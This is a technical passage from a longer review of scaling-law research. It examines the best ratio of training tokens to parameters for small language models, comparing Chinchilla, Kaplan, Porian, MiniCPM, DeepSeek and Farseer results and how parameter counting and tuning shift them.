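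If the stretch raises each model's size, relative to the average, to the power s, the fitted exponent for model size changes from α to α/s. The best ratio falls by about 6% for every tenfold increase in compute with the refit's exponents, and by 15% with s = 1.1. The optimal run for a one-billion-parameter model takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one for a 100-million-parameter model, so with s = 1.1 the smaller model's best ratio would be 40% above the larger one's, instead of 12%. But a stretch of 1.1 requires the smallest model's parameter count to be wrong by a factor of 1.8 relative to the largest model's, and by the formula above, even a ratio 40% off raises the loss by less than 0.1%.

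The 20-to-1 result therefore holds up under plausible counting mistakes. This only partly supports the ratio for small models, because recounting leaves the losses unchanged and so cannot show whether Hoffmann's team trained its smallest models with poor settings.

Czech and colleagues measured the bias of the isoFLOP method, which fits parabolas that misplace the optimum when α and β differ. On noiseless data generated from Hoffmann's published law, the method underestimated the optimal number of tokens by 0.3% for model sizes from half to twice the optimum, and by 5.1% for sizes from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. At fixed compute, 5% fewer tokens also means 5% more parameters, so the ratio comes out about 10% too low, or 18 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

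This bias depends on the exponents and the range of model sizes, not on the compute budget, so it applies equally to small models, but it is too small to matter for them. It should be smaller still under the Besiroglu refit, because α and β are closer together there than in Hoffmann's published law.

A bigger problem arises when the model sizes a team tests are not centred on the optimum, which the team does not know in advance. Czech and colleagues see signs of this in the published curves for Chinchilla, for Meta's Llama 3 and for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Using the Llama 3 data, they found that the parabola method gave an optimal number of tokens for the 405-billion-parameter model about 60% higher than a direct fit of the additive law did, which raises the ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of about 2.6. That error comes from extrapolating to nearly 4,000 times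 the largest budget in the data. For small models, the practical lesson is to test sizes on both sides of the expected optimum. A direct fit of the additive law also makes better use of the runs. In simulations with perfectly centred sizes, the parabola method's estimates of the scaling exponent had about eight times the variance of the direct fit's.

Direct fits have their own weakness, because very different coefficients can match the same runs almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the additive law in the standard way to four sets of training runs, including Hoffmann's and one with models from 17 million to 17 billion parameters. They then searched for other coefficients that fitted each set at least as well. They used the different coefficients to forecast the loss at 20 tokens per parameter, for up to 300 times the largest budget. The forecasts differed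 by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

Some of this spread arises because the standard fitting routine stops short of the best fit, with an error between 2% and 180% above the lowest achievable. But better optimisation does not remove the problem. In an artificial example with ten data points, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still gave forecasts that differed 75-fold.

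These numbers describe forecasts for larger models at a fixed ratio, so they do not measure the uncertainty in the best ratio for small ones. But fits that agree within the range of the data can diverge outside it, for smaller models as well as larger ones. Hoffmann's lowest isoFLOP budget was about four times what an optimal 100-million-parameter run needs, so a prediction at that size stays fairly close to the data. It was about 350 times what an optimal 10-million-parameter run needs, so a ratio extrapolated to that size deserves much less trust.

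The predicted best ratio also depends on which runs are included in the fit. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most trained only models smaller than one billion parameters. They then fitted scaling laws to their own models, which ranged from 12 million to one billion parameters, and to data from Besiroglu et al. and Porian et al. Keeping only models of up to about 100 million parameters caused a major shift in the predicted ratio.

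Leaving out some of the ratios also skewed the estimated optimum. When Li and colleagues fitted their law only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the optimum came out below 18 at budgets above 10^22 FLOPs, and when they used only runs with at least 22, it came out above 22. A study that tests a narrow band of ratios can therefore confirm what its designers expected.

The same paper also has evidence for 20 tokens per parameter at small sizes. The data from Porian and colleagues cover models of 5 to 901 million parameters, each trained with a batch size and learning rate chosen for its size. Li and colleagues fitted the additive law to these runs from five different sets of starting values, and four of the five gave a ratio similar to Hoffmann's. When they left embeddings out of the parameter counts, the fitted law changed substantially.

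In their own models, the best peak learning rate was 0.004 at 12 million parameters and 0.001 at one billion. Using one rate for every size, instead of the best rate for each, greatly changed the fitted law, even though the models, text and fitting method were the same.

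## Why early small-scale experiments gave a different answer

The Hoffmann fits and the Cerebras trials both put the best ratio for small models at around 20 to 30 tokens per parameter. The earlier OpenAI study by Kaplan and colleagues, which included far smaller models than either, concluded that the best ratio rises steeply as models shrink, to several hundred tokens per parameter at 10 million parameters. Later work attributed most of the difference to how the OpenAI team counted parameters and to training settings that suited large models better than small ones.

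### The 2020 law in its own terms

Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, on WebText2, a collection of about 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. A standard run took 250,000 steps with a batch of 524,288 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens. That is nearly six passes through the data, enough to bring most of the models close to convergence. The team then compared losses partway through the runs to find which model size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.

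They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. With C in petaflop-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs), the constants are

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73 and D = 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27.

Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of about 15 × C^−0.46, so ten times the compute cuts the best ratio to about a third. The law gives about 330 tokens per parameter for a 10-million-parameter model, 77 at 100 million, 18 at one billion and little more than 1 at 70 billion. These figures assume a batch size at which training uses twice the minimum number of tokens. With very small batches, the ratios would be about half as large. Depending on the batch size, the law's ratio equals Hoffmann's 20 to 1 at between 300 and 900 million parameters, and it is higher for smaller models.

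The reason is the number of training steps. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss with one term for model size and one for steps. In their fit, the best number of steps grows only as C^0.03, where C is compute, from a base of about 5,400. Tokens increase mainly because larger runs can make good use of larger batches. Since a small model needs nearly as many steps as a large one, it trains on a great many tokens per parameter.

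The team knew that its standard batch of 524,288 tokens was too large for small runs. Above a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra tokens in each step bring little benefit. The team estimated this size as 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens, where L is the loss. At a loss of 3 nats it is about 1.1 million tokens, well above the standard batch. At 6 nats, where small models spend much of their training, it is about 39,000, so the standard batch was 13 times too large. Instead of retraining the models with smaller batches, the team adjusted the results afterwards, dividing the compute of a run at 3 nats by about 1.5 and that of a run at 6 nats by about 14. This correction lowered the exponent to 0.73 from 0.88, according to Porian and colleagues.

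Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs, which can often tolerate higher rates than runs trained to convergence.

The 2020 law helped to determine the size of GPT-3 and several later models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates it in FLOPs as N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and compares the resulting loss with the best possible loss, assuming that Hoffmann's additive law is true. If we make the same comparison with the Besiroglu refit, the 2020 law wastes about 5% of the compute at 1.5 × 10^18 FLOPs, where it gives a model of 68 million parameters and the refit's optimum is 100 million. A developer working at that scale would barely have noticed the waste. At Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, the law gives about 800 billion parameters, with 0.15 tokens for each, and wastes about 85% of the compute.

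### How leaving out embeddings changes the exponent

Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts because nearly all their models then fell on one line of loss against parameter count. When they included embeddings, models with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers reached different losses. They suggested that the embedding table could be made smaller without hurting performance.

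Pearce and Song showed what this choice does to the compute-optimal exponent. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the layers hold about 12 × l × d² parameters, where l is the number of layers and d is the width, meaning the length of the vector that represents each token. Designers usually increase l and d together, so the layers grow roughly as d³. The embedding table holds one vector per vocabulary entry, so it grows only as d, which is the cube root of the rest. If N is the number of non-embedding parameters, then

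N_total = N + ωN^(1/3).

Fitting this to the models listed in the Hoffmann paper gave ω = 47,491. When Pearce and Song fitted the exponent as well, they got 0.34, close to a third. A model has equal numbers of embedding and non-embedding parameters when N^(2/3) = ω, which happens at about 10 million non-embedding parameters. With Kaplan's larger vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens compared with Hoffmann's 32,000, the numbers would be equal at about 21 million.

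The 2020 study left embeddings out of both the parameter count and the compute count, which shifts the measured optimum for small models. If embeddings make up half of a model's parameters and the non-embedding parameters grow by 1%, the embeddings grow by only a third of a percent, so the whole model grows by about 0.67%. The loss depends on the whole model, so at a fixed compute budget that excludes embeddings, the extra parameters seem to lower the loss less than they would in a large model, and the optimum shifts towards more tokens. The effect almost disappears in a billion-parameter model.

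The table applies this to the Besiroglu refit. The third and fourth columns use the same loss formula and differ only in whether model size and compute include embeddings.

| Non-embedding parameters | Embeddings as share of total | Best ratio, everything counted | Best ratio, embeddings left out | Best ratio, 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83% | 29 | 1,500 | 1,400 |
| 10 million | 51% | 28 | 170 | 330 |
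| 100 million | 18% | 25 | 44 | 77 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 23 | 26 | 18 |

A nearly constant ratio turns into one that falls from 1,500 to 26, which is close to the pattern in the 2020 law.

Pearce and Song got their exponent by simulation. They used the Hoffmann law to generate loss curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion to match Kaplan's range, and fitted a power law to the best model at each level of non-embedding compute. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's original coefficients and 0.78 with the refit. The true relation is a curve on logarithmic axes. With the refit's coefficients, its slope is about 0.76 for the smallest models, rises to about 0.85 near the even split and then falls to 0.51 for large models, so a straight line fitted to the small models would be misleading if extended to larger ones.

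They also trained five models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, on a collection of books. They trained each model on 262 or 524 million tokens, using the best of four learning rates. The best model size grew as C^0.49 when they counted all parameters and as C^0.74 when they counted only non-embedding parameters. The same set of runs therefore reproduced the gap between the two studies.

These models differ greatly from any that a developer would use. They had a context of only 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. With that vocabulary, a model with 0.8 million parameters can have a width of only about 16, so nearly all of its parameters are embeddings. The experiment is good evidence that the way parameters are counted can produce Kaplan's exponent, but weak evidence about the best ratio for a model with 100 million parameters.

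Pearce and Song used the same small models to test Hoffmann's explanation that Kaplan's team had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. The schedule made little difference. The exponent was 0.49 with a constant learning rate, 0.46 with a single decaying schedule per model, and 0.49 with six separate runs per model, each decaying to its own end point. Tuning the learning rate made more difference, since using one rate for all five sizes, instead of the best for each, gave 0.58.

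### The Porian experiments, one correction at a time

Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce the 2020 result and then remove its causes one by one. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two datasets. RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens of general web text, and OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens and resembles Kaplan's data. They used isoFLOP curves to find the best model size at each of 12 compute budgets, from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs.

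Nine of those budgets are below the smallest that Hoffmann's team used. The best models in the final experiment have from about 11 million to about 550 million parameters, so these runs give direct measurements in a range where the Hoffmann paper only extrapolates.

Each row below keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row uses a constant learning rate instead of a decaying one. As before, an exponent of 0.5 means that the best ratio is the same at every budget. The ranges show the lowest and highest values of the best ratio across the budgets.

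| Experiment | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best ratios, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best ratios, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 | 0.864 | 5 to 2,617 |
| Count the output layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 | 0.699 | 8 to 262 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 7 to 50 | 0.603 | 7 to 55 |
| Match decay to run length | 0.571 | 10 to 39 | 0.574 | 7 to 42 |
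| Tune batch size and learning rate | 0.497 | 14 to 16 | 0.518 | 11 to 22 |

Nearly all the change is at the high end of the range, which corresponds to the smallest budgets and models.

The 2020 compute formula left out the output layer, which scores each candidate for the next token by multiplying the model's final vector by a set of weights for every entry in the vocabulary. Unlike looking up a token's vector in the embedding table, this step requires multiplications. Porian and colleagues' smallest model has a width of 96 and a vocabulary of 50,432, so its output layer has 4.8 million weights, while all its other layers together have 0.33 million.

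The output layer makes up 94% of the 5-million-parameter model, 82% of the 10-million one, 30% of the 108-million one and 8% of the 901-million one. If all four models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, Kaplan's way of counting, which excludes the output layer, would give 313 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 22 for the largest.

Training usually starts with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a tiny value, because large steps from random starting weights can make a model diverge. The warm-up in the 2020 runs lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. A model with fewer than 79 million parameters reaches 20 tokens per parameter before such a warm-up ends. Its learning rate is still below the peak, so it performs worse than it otherwise would and catches up only if it trains for far longer. This makes the measured best ratio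 high for small models.

Porian and colleagues used a warm-up of one token per parameter. On a 108-million-parameter model trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, they tested warm-ups from a quarter of that length to 16 times it. The loss was 3.532 nats at the standard length, 3.536 at four times that length and 3.586 at 16 times, which is about as long as Kaplan's warm-up. The Cerebras warm-up was 3.4 tokens per parameter for the 111-million-parameter model. Judging by these losses, it would have done almost no harm in training runs of about 20 tokens per parameter, although it could still have hurt the shortest trials.

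**Learning-rate decay.** Hoffmann's team had stressed this factor, but Porian and colleagues found that it mattered least. Kaplan's learning rate fell towards zero over 131 billion tokens. The best run at each budget in these experiments used at most 10 billion tokens, by which point the rate had dropped by less than 1.5%, so it was practically constant. Matching the decay to each run's length lowered the exponent by only 0.03. It also lowered the loss, especially at larger budgets, so it is still worth using.

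A fixed batch size gives a small model very few weight updates. The table compares a fixed batch of 524,288 tokens with tuned batch sizes and learning rates, for models trained at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Updates with the fixed batch | Tuned batch, tokens | Updates with the tuned batch | Tuned learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 197 | 41,000 | 2,500 | 0.013 |
| 108 million | 4,100 | 328,000 | 6,600 | 0.0047 |
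| 901 million | 34,000 | 1,311,000 | 14,000 | 0.0024 |

The fixed learning rate was 0.003, close to the best value for the largest models but less than a quarter of the best value for the smallest. Small batches also needed a change to the optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into weight updates. The optimiser scales each update using a running average of recent squared gradients. Small batches make those gradients noisy, so the average has to cover more past steps. Without this change, results at small batch sizes were poor.

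Shortening the warm-up and tuning these settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets but by very little at the largest. A reduction of 0.5 nats is far larger than the 0.35% difference in loss between the best ratio and twice that ratio.

The size of each step in the table depends partly on the order of the corrections. Porian and colleagues also ran the tuned models with only two of the original choices put back, the long warm-up and the omission of the output layer from the count. They got an exponent of 0.717, close to Kaplan's 0.73, with best ratios from 12 to 345. This suggests that the batch-size correction made on paper in 2020 was about right, and that the rest of the gap came from the warm-up and the counting.

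Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to how parameters are counted, while in the Porian runs counting accounts for 0.13 of a total drop of 0.34. Pearce and Song's simulation goes down to models with fewer than a thousand non-embedding parameters, where embeddings make up almost all of the parameters, and it omits warm-up because the Hoffmann law does. The Porian breakdown is the better guide for models from 5 to 901 million parameters, since it comes from training runs at those sizes. When Schaeffer and colleagues added a constant to Hoffmann's parameter counts, the fitted size exponent α rose by amounts similar to those in both studies.

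### Whether tuning at 20 tokens per parameter decided the result

Porian and colleagues' final ratios, 14 to 16 tokens per parameter, are close to the ratio at which they tuned their settings. They chose batch sizes and learning rates from a sweep of 642 runs on six models with 5 to 221 million parameters, and every run used 20 tokens per parameter. Tuning at that ratio could have biased the estimated optimum toward it.

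They raise this objection themselves and think it unlikely to matter. They argue that the untuned settings already favoured high ratios, because long runs had enough updates even with an oversized batch, so tuning for those runs would gain little.

They also estimated how perfect tuning would change the exponent, using losses recorded during the sweep to find the best settings for every ratio between 2 and 20. For models above 15 million parameters and ratios above 10, the settings they had used came within 0.01 nats of the best loss. Subtracting the estimated excess from each loss and refitting moved the exponent by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's value. Their original settings also gave an exponent near 0.5 on OpenWebText2, where they had done no tuning.

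This reply is convincing about the exponent but somewhat less so about the ratio. The sweep stopped at 20 tokens per parameter, so the team assumed that the excess loss between 20 and 30 mirrored the excess below 20. Nobody measured whether a small model trained at 40 tokens per parameter, with its own settings, would do better than these runs suggest.

The possible error is small, though. An excess of 0.01 nats is about 0.25% of a loss of 4 nats. If it grew steadily from the smallest to the largest of five models covering a fourfold range of sizes, it would shift the apparent best ratio by about 6%. Below 15 million parameters the excess was larger, so the measured ratio is less reliable there. Bias towards the tuned ratio would also have raised the result, but it came out below 20.

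No experiment in the series also combined tuned settings with a decaying learning rate, which most developers use. The estimate of 14 to 16 tokens per parameter applies to a constant rate. Even so, the difference between 15 and the refit's 25 tokens per parameter changes the loss of a 100-million-parameter model by only about 0.2%.

### Whether any trend with compute remains

The 2020 study also differed from Hoffmann's in the form of its law. Kaplan's formula linked model size and data, which the additive law treats as independent, and a recent paper brings the link back. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted

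L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which is the additive law when k = 1. In their main fits k came out between 0.31 and 0.45, and the formula predicted losses better than the additive law, above all for runs with very high or very low ratios. The exponent k does not itself move the best ratio, because raising a positive quantity to a positive power leaves its minimum in the same place. But α and β take different values once k is free, and the best ratio depends on them.

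Videau and colleagues analyzed 404 runs from an existing dataset called Farseer, with models from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They used the slopes of the measured losses, without assuming any formula, and found that the best ratio fell as compute C grew, roughly as C^−0.14. An additive fit to the same runs gave a nearly constant ratio. On their own grid of 134 runs, with models from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, the new formula gave a ratio that rose as about C^0.07.

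When compute increases a hundredfold, the best ratio halves under the Farseer trend and rises by 40% under the one Videau and colleagues found. The 2020 law would divide it by eight. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction of the trend depends on the data and the architecture, and they warn that poorly tuned grids can shift the inferred ratio. They set batch size and learning rate by formula for every run in their own grid, so crude settings like those used in 2020 probably did not cause the rise. A mild trend in either direction may well be real, but it is much too small to make several hundred tokens per parameter the best ratio at 10 million parameters.

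### What counts as a parameter when embeddings dominate

Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google, has 170 million parameters in its embeddings and 100 million in its transformer blocks (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*). The embeddings are this large because the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, eight times as many as Hoffmann's. Lacombe and Kenealy say the large vocabulary helps the model with rare and specialised words.

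For this model, "20 tokens per parameter" means 5.4 billion training tokens if we count all parameters, and 2 billion if we count only the blocks, as Kaplan and colleagues did. Those 2 billion tokens are 7.4 per parameter on the full count.

With a large vocabulary, this problem also affects much larger models. The constant ω in Pearce and Song's formula is proportional to vocabulary size, so it is about 380,000 for 256,000 tokens. The formula then predicts 176 million embedding parameters for a model with 100 million other parameters, close to the real figure for Gemma. Embedding and non-embedding parameters are equal at about 235 million each, up from 10 million. Even the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has 302 million embedding parameters.

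Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters, because embeddings hold useful information about words and do more than convert tokens into vectors of the right length. Porian and colleagues counted only the blocks and the output layer, whose weights take part in multiplications and so determine the compute. The two counts agree in the many models that use one table for both embeddings and output. The Porian models had two separate tables, so including the embedding table makes a flat ratio rise with model size. It doubles the 5-million-parameter model to 10 million and lowers its ratio from 15 to less than 8, while the 901-million-parameter model's ratio only drops from 15 to 14.

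Hoffmann's figure is based on a parameter count that includes the embedding table once. Even with that count, the figure may not apply to Gemma 3 270M. Embeddings make up 63% of Gemma's parameters but would make up only about 11% in a model of the same total size in Hoffmann's series, and the Hoffmann data don't show how a model with Gemma's split behaves. Including the embedding table makes Gemma's parameter count 2.7 times larger. According to the refit, missing the best ratio by that factor at fixed compute raises the loss by about 0.7%.

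## Results that put the optimum well above or below 20

The tuned runs of Porian and colleagues gave a best ratio of about 15 tokens per parameter, and the refitted Hoffmann law gives about 25 for a 100-million-parameter model. Other teams have reported values from 8 to 192. One explanation is that the optimum depends on the training text, the architecture and the optimiser, so no single ratio exists. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) formalises this view. It defines a model family as a set of rules that fixes every detail of the architecture for a given number of parameters. The family and the mix of training data together determine how loss depends on model size and tokens, so changing either can change the best ratio.

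That is possible, but we would also expect a spread from 8 to 192 if some teams had measured the ratio badly.

### MiniCPM's ratio of 192

The highest figure comes from *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on two small models from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, with 1.2 and 2.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings.

To measure loss across model sizes and run lengths, Hoffmann's team had to train each model size again for every run length, because the learning-rate decay had to end with the run. Hu's team kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up and lowered it only in a short final stage, about 10% of the tokens. They could branch off from any point in the constant stage, decay the learning rate, and reach roughly the loss of a full cosine run of the same length, so one long run per model size gave results for several run lengths.

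"MiniCPM: Unveiling the Potential of Small Language Models with Scalable Training Strategies" trained models of six sizes, from 40 million to 2 billion parameters, and branched off runs at six points between 10 and 60 tokens per parameter. It then fitted the additive law to the losses on five held-out datasets. The average exponents were 0.29 for model size and 0.23 for data, and the average best ratio was 192 tokens per parameter.

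That ratio is more than three times the highest in any training run, so it comes from the formula and not from a comparison of trained models. Two models that differ in size by a factor r reach the same loss with the same compute when the optimal size is midway between theirs on a logarithmic scale. The smaller model then has r times the optimal ratio, and the larger has the optimal ratio divided by r. Neighbouring sizes in this experiment differ by a little over a factor of two on average. If the optimum were 192, neighbours would have equal losses at the same compute when the smaller had seen about 420 tokens per parameter and the larger about 90. No model saw much more than 60, so any equal losses measured at the same compute would put the optimum below that.

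The formula is also unreliable at ratios this high. With these exponents, the best ratio depends on the quotient of the two fitted coefficients raised to the power 3.8, so a 10% error in the quotient changes the ratio by about 44%. Hu and colleagues note that the curve misses the last checkpoints of the 110- and 250-million-parameter models, which are the runs with the most tokens per parameter. Under their law, the best ratio also rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, yet they give a single average without stating the compute budget it applies to.

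The paper offers two other comparisons in support of a high ratio, but neither supports 192. Hu's team read the training curves of Meta's Llama 2 models off a published figure and estimated that the 34-billion-parameter model was about to overtake the 13-billion one at 10^23 FLOPs, when the smaller model had seen about 100 tokens per parameter. The same estimate for the 34- and 70-billion models gives about 70. The team took these ratios as rough values of the optimum, but a model about to be overtaken by a larger one is already past its optimum. To adjust for this, one can divide each ratio by the number of times larger the bigger model is, which gives 38 and 35.

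The other comparison used a 36-million-parameter model, which needed about four times the compute to match a 166-million-parameter model trained at 40 tokens per parameter. With equal compute, the smaller model would have seen about 850 tokens per parameter. If the optimum were 192 tokens per parameter, both ratios would be off by nearly the same factor, and the two models should have performed about equally well at equal compute.

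Hu's team left embeddings out of its parameter counts, which explains some of the gap for the smallest models. If the scaling runs used the larger of MiniCPM's two vocabularies, with 122,753 tokens, the embedding table of the 36-million-parameter model would hold another 63 million parameters, and counting them would lower a ratio of 192 to 70. For a 500-million-parameter model, the ratio would fall only to about 144. Poor tuning is a less likely cause, because the team rescaled its settings with model width, as the Cerebras team did in its retrained models, and found the best learning rate near 0.01 at 40, 100, 300 and 500 million parameters.

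Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between their ratio of 192 tokens per parameter and Hoffmann's of about 20 to a more recent training setup. Porian and colleagues disagree, because their own setup included most of the advances in Llama 2 and still gave results close to Hoffmann's. With enough compute to train a 100-million-parameter model at 25 tokens per parameter, a developer using a ratio of 192 would train a 36-million-parameter model instead. The Besiroglu refit predicts that the smaller model's loss would be about 3% higher.

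### Ten to twelve tokens per parameter

The scaling runs in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* gave a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter. The team, mostly at Apple, was studying how to choose training documents, and it fitted scaling laws to compare 11 datasets fairly. The datasets came from two pools of web text, one with 24 trillion tokens and the other with 6.3 trillion, including 1.9 trillion rewritten by a language model.

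For each dataset, the team trained 53 models in eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. Five of those sizes were below one billion. Training lengths ranged from 1.1 billion to 152 billion tokens. The batch size increased with the length of the run, from about 260,000 tokens to 2.1 million, so even the shortest run had about 4,200 weight updates. The team fitted the additive law with the same kind of error function as Besiroglu and colleagues, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the runs 4,000 times.

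The best ratio of tokens to parameters showed no clear trend with compute and was about the same for every method of choosing documents, even though the best method needed only about a fifth of the compute that unfiltered text needed to reach the same benchmark accuracy. This comparison is the best available test of whether better data changes the ratio.

The evidence is weaker for the smallest models. The shortest run of the 50-million-parameter model already reached 22 tokens per parameter, and the lowest compute budget, 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, corresponds to an optimal model of about 300 million parameters. For one of the unfiltered pools, the published coefficients give an optimal ratio of about 11 tokens per parameter at one billion parameters and 13 at 100 million. The team also fitted the law to each of ten benchmarks separately. Those fits give optimal ratios of 8 to 14 at one billion parameters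 and 10 to 26 at 100 million, though the 100-million figures are extrapolations.

Both this ratio and Hoffmann's count embeddings as parameters, so the counting method does not explain why this one is lower. The Porian experiments left out the embedding table, which explains most of the difference between their ratio and this one. Including the table lowers Porian's ratio from 15 to between 11 and 12 for the 108-million-parameter model. The two recent studies therefore agree fairly well despite using different data and settings, and both ratios are roughly half the refit's value.

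In 2026, Andrej Karpathy reported a still lower ratio of about 8 for nanochat, his open-source code for training small chat models cheaply. Nanochat trains most of its weights with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling each weight's update separately. If Muon lets a model learn more from each token, the best split would shift towards larger models and fewer tokens. But nanochat also differs from Hoffmann's setup in its architecture and training text, so isolating Muon's effect would take two sets of runs that differ only in the optimiser.

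### DeepSeek's two datasets

The Chinese company DeepSeek did its own scaling study for DeepSeek LLM, a family of open models, and published it in 2024. It used eight compute budgets from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and about ten combinations of model size and data at each. It also tuned the batch size and learning rate for each budget. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) reprints the fitted formulas:

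M = 0.1715 × C^0.5243 and D = 5.8316 × C^0.4757.

The survey calls M the model size, but M times D equals C, so M has to be the compute per token, or about six times the number of non-embedding parameters. Dividing by six gives these optimal models:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Non-embedding parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 23 million | 30 |
| 1.6 × 10^18 | 100 million | 27 |
| 1.3 × 10^20 | 1 billion | 21 |
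| 3 × 10^20 | 1.6 billion | 21 |

On its main dataset, DeepSeek found almost the same ratios as the Besiroglu refit, which gives 25 tokens per parameter at 100 million parameters and 23 at one billion. DeepSeek's training budgets go well below Hoffmann's lowest, so its results are direct evidence for small models.

DeepSeek found that the best model size grew as C^0.578 on OpenWebText2, the smaller of the two datasets that Porian's team later used. At that rate, the best ratio would fall by a factor of about 3.5 between the lowest and highest budgets, compared with a drop of a third on the main dataset. DeepSeek attributed the difference to the higher quality of OpenWebText2.

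Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.518 on the same dataset, with an uncertainty range of 0.49 to 0.54. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated their data. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens, and by DeepSeek's main law the optimal run at the highest budget uses 32 billion. A model half as large would go through the dataset about twice at that budget. Repetition would raise the loss of the smaller models most, since they see the most tokens, and this would shift the apparent optimum towards larger models as the budget grew.

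This explanation is numerically plausible. Between the lowest and highest budgets, the difference between the two exponents shifts the best ratio by a factor of about 2.6. Missing the optimum by that much raises the loss by only around half a percent, and Muennighoff and colleagues found a penalty of about that size after four passes through the data. But repetition would have affected only the highest few budgets, and Porian's team did not test the idea. The learning rates in the two studies also differed by a factor of two to three. DeepSeek's own explanation looks weaker now that the Apple team has varied the quality of its data widely without changing the ratio.

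### The Farseer law

The additive law assumes that doubling the training tokens removes the same share of the data penalty whatever the size of the model. Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company StepFun, dropped that assumption. Their law, which they named Farseer, is

L = U(N) + B(N) × D^(−A(N)).

U is the lowest loss a model of size N can reach, B is the size of the data penalty, and A is the rate at which more text shrinks that penalty. Each has the form exp(a × N^p + b) with its own a, p and b, making nine constants in all.

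The team trained about 1,000 models, using about 3 million GPU hours. The main grid has 337 combinations of model size and training length. Its 21 sizes range from 201 million to 6.4 billion parameters, each about 1.2 times the size of the one before. Ten of them are below one billion parameters, or eight if embeddings are included in the count. The team measured loss in bits per character on 30 million tokens of separate text.

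They fitted the law in three steps:

1. For each model size, they took the difference between the loss at D tokens and at 1.4 times D. This cancels U, and on logarithmic axes the differences fell close to a straight line, which gave A and B for that size.
2. They fitted curves to show how A and B change with model size.
3. They subtracted the data penalty from every measured loss and fitted U to what was left.

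By the published coefficients, doubling the tokens removes less of the data penalty as models grow, from about 25% for a 200-million-parameter model to 20% at one billion and 14% at five billion. The law predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, four times the size of the largest in the grid, to within 0.5%. Across six such tests its average error was 0.5%, compared with 2.7% for the additive law.

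Li and colleagues conclude that the best number of training tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute and is about 20 only between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs. Training a one-billion-parameter model at a ratio of 20 takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs, so the best ratio for most smaller models would be below 20.

Farseer predicts loss accurately, but that does not make its optimal ratios reliable, because the loss is so flat near the optimum that a small error in the formula can move the lowest point a long way. Solving for the optimum with the published coefficients gives 22 tokens per parameter at 200 million parameters, 11 at one billion, 11 at five billion and 14 at 25 billion. The ratio falls and then rises slightly, whereas the paper's plot shows a steady rise. Rounding could explain the difference, because changing one exponent from 0.123 to 0.1235 moves the result at one billion parameters from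 11 to 18. That sensitivity also means that nobody can recover the trend from the published formula.

The trend is also uncertain because Videau and colleagues found a falling ratio in the same runs. The grid does not test the upper end of the claimed rise, since the 6.4-billion-parameter model was never trained on more than 14 tokens per parameter. Every run had a 2,000-step warm-up regardless of length, which may have inflated the best ratio at the lower end. A fixed warm-up had this effect to a greater degree on small models in the 2020 OpenAI study.

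Li and colleagues also point out that their rising ratio matches how developers trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Developers often overtrain on purpose, so the match is weak evidence about the optimum.

How they count embeddings matters more for small models. They fitted the law with and without embedding parameters, and both versions matched the grid. When they extrapolated to 25 billion parameters, leaving embeddings out reduced the error to less than a quarter of what it was with them included. This is a good reason to leave them out when predicting large models, but it is weak evidence about small ones. The smallest model in the grid has 201 million parameters without embeddings and 335 million with them, so a ratio of 22 tokens per parameter without embeddings becomes 13 with them.

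### Other languages and tokenisers

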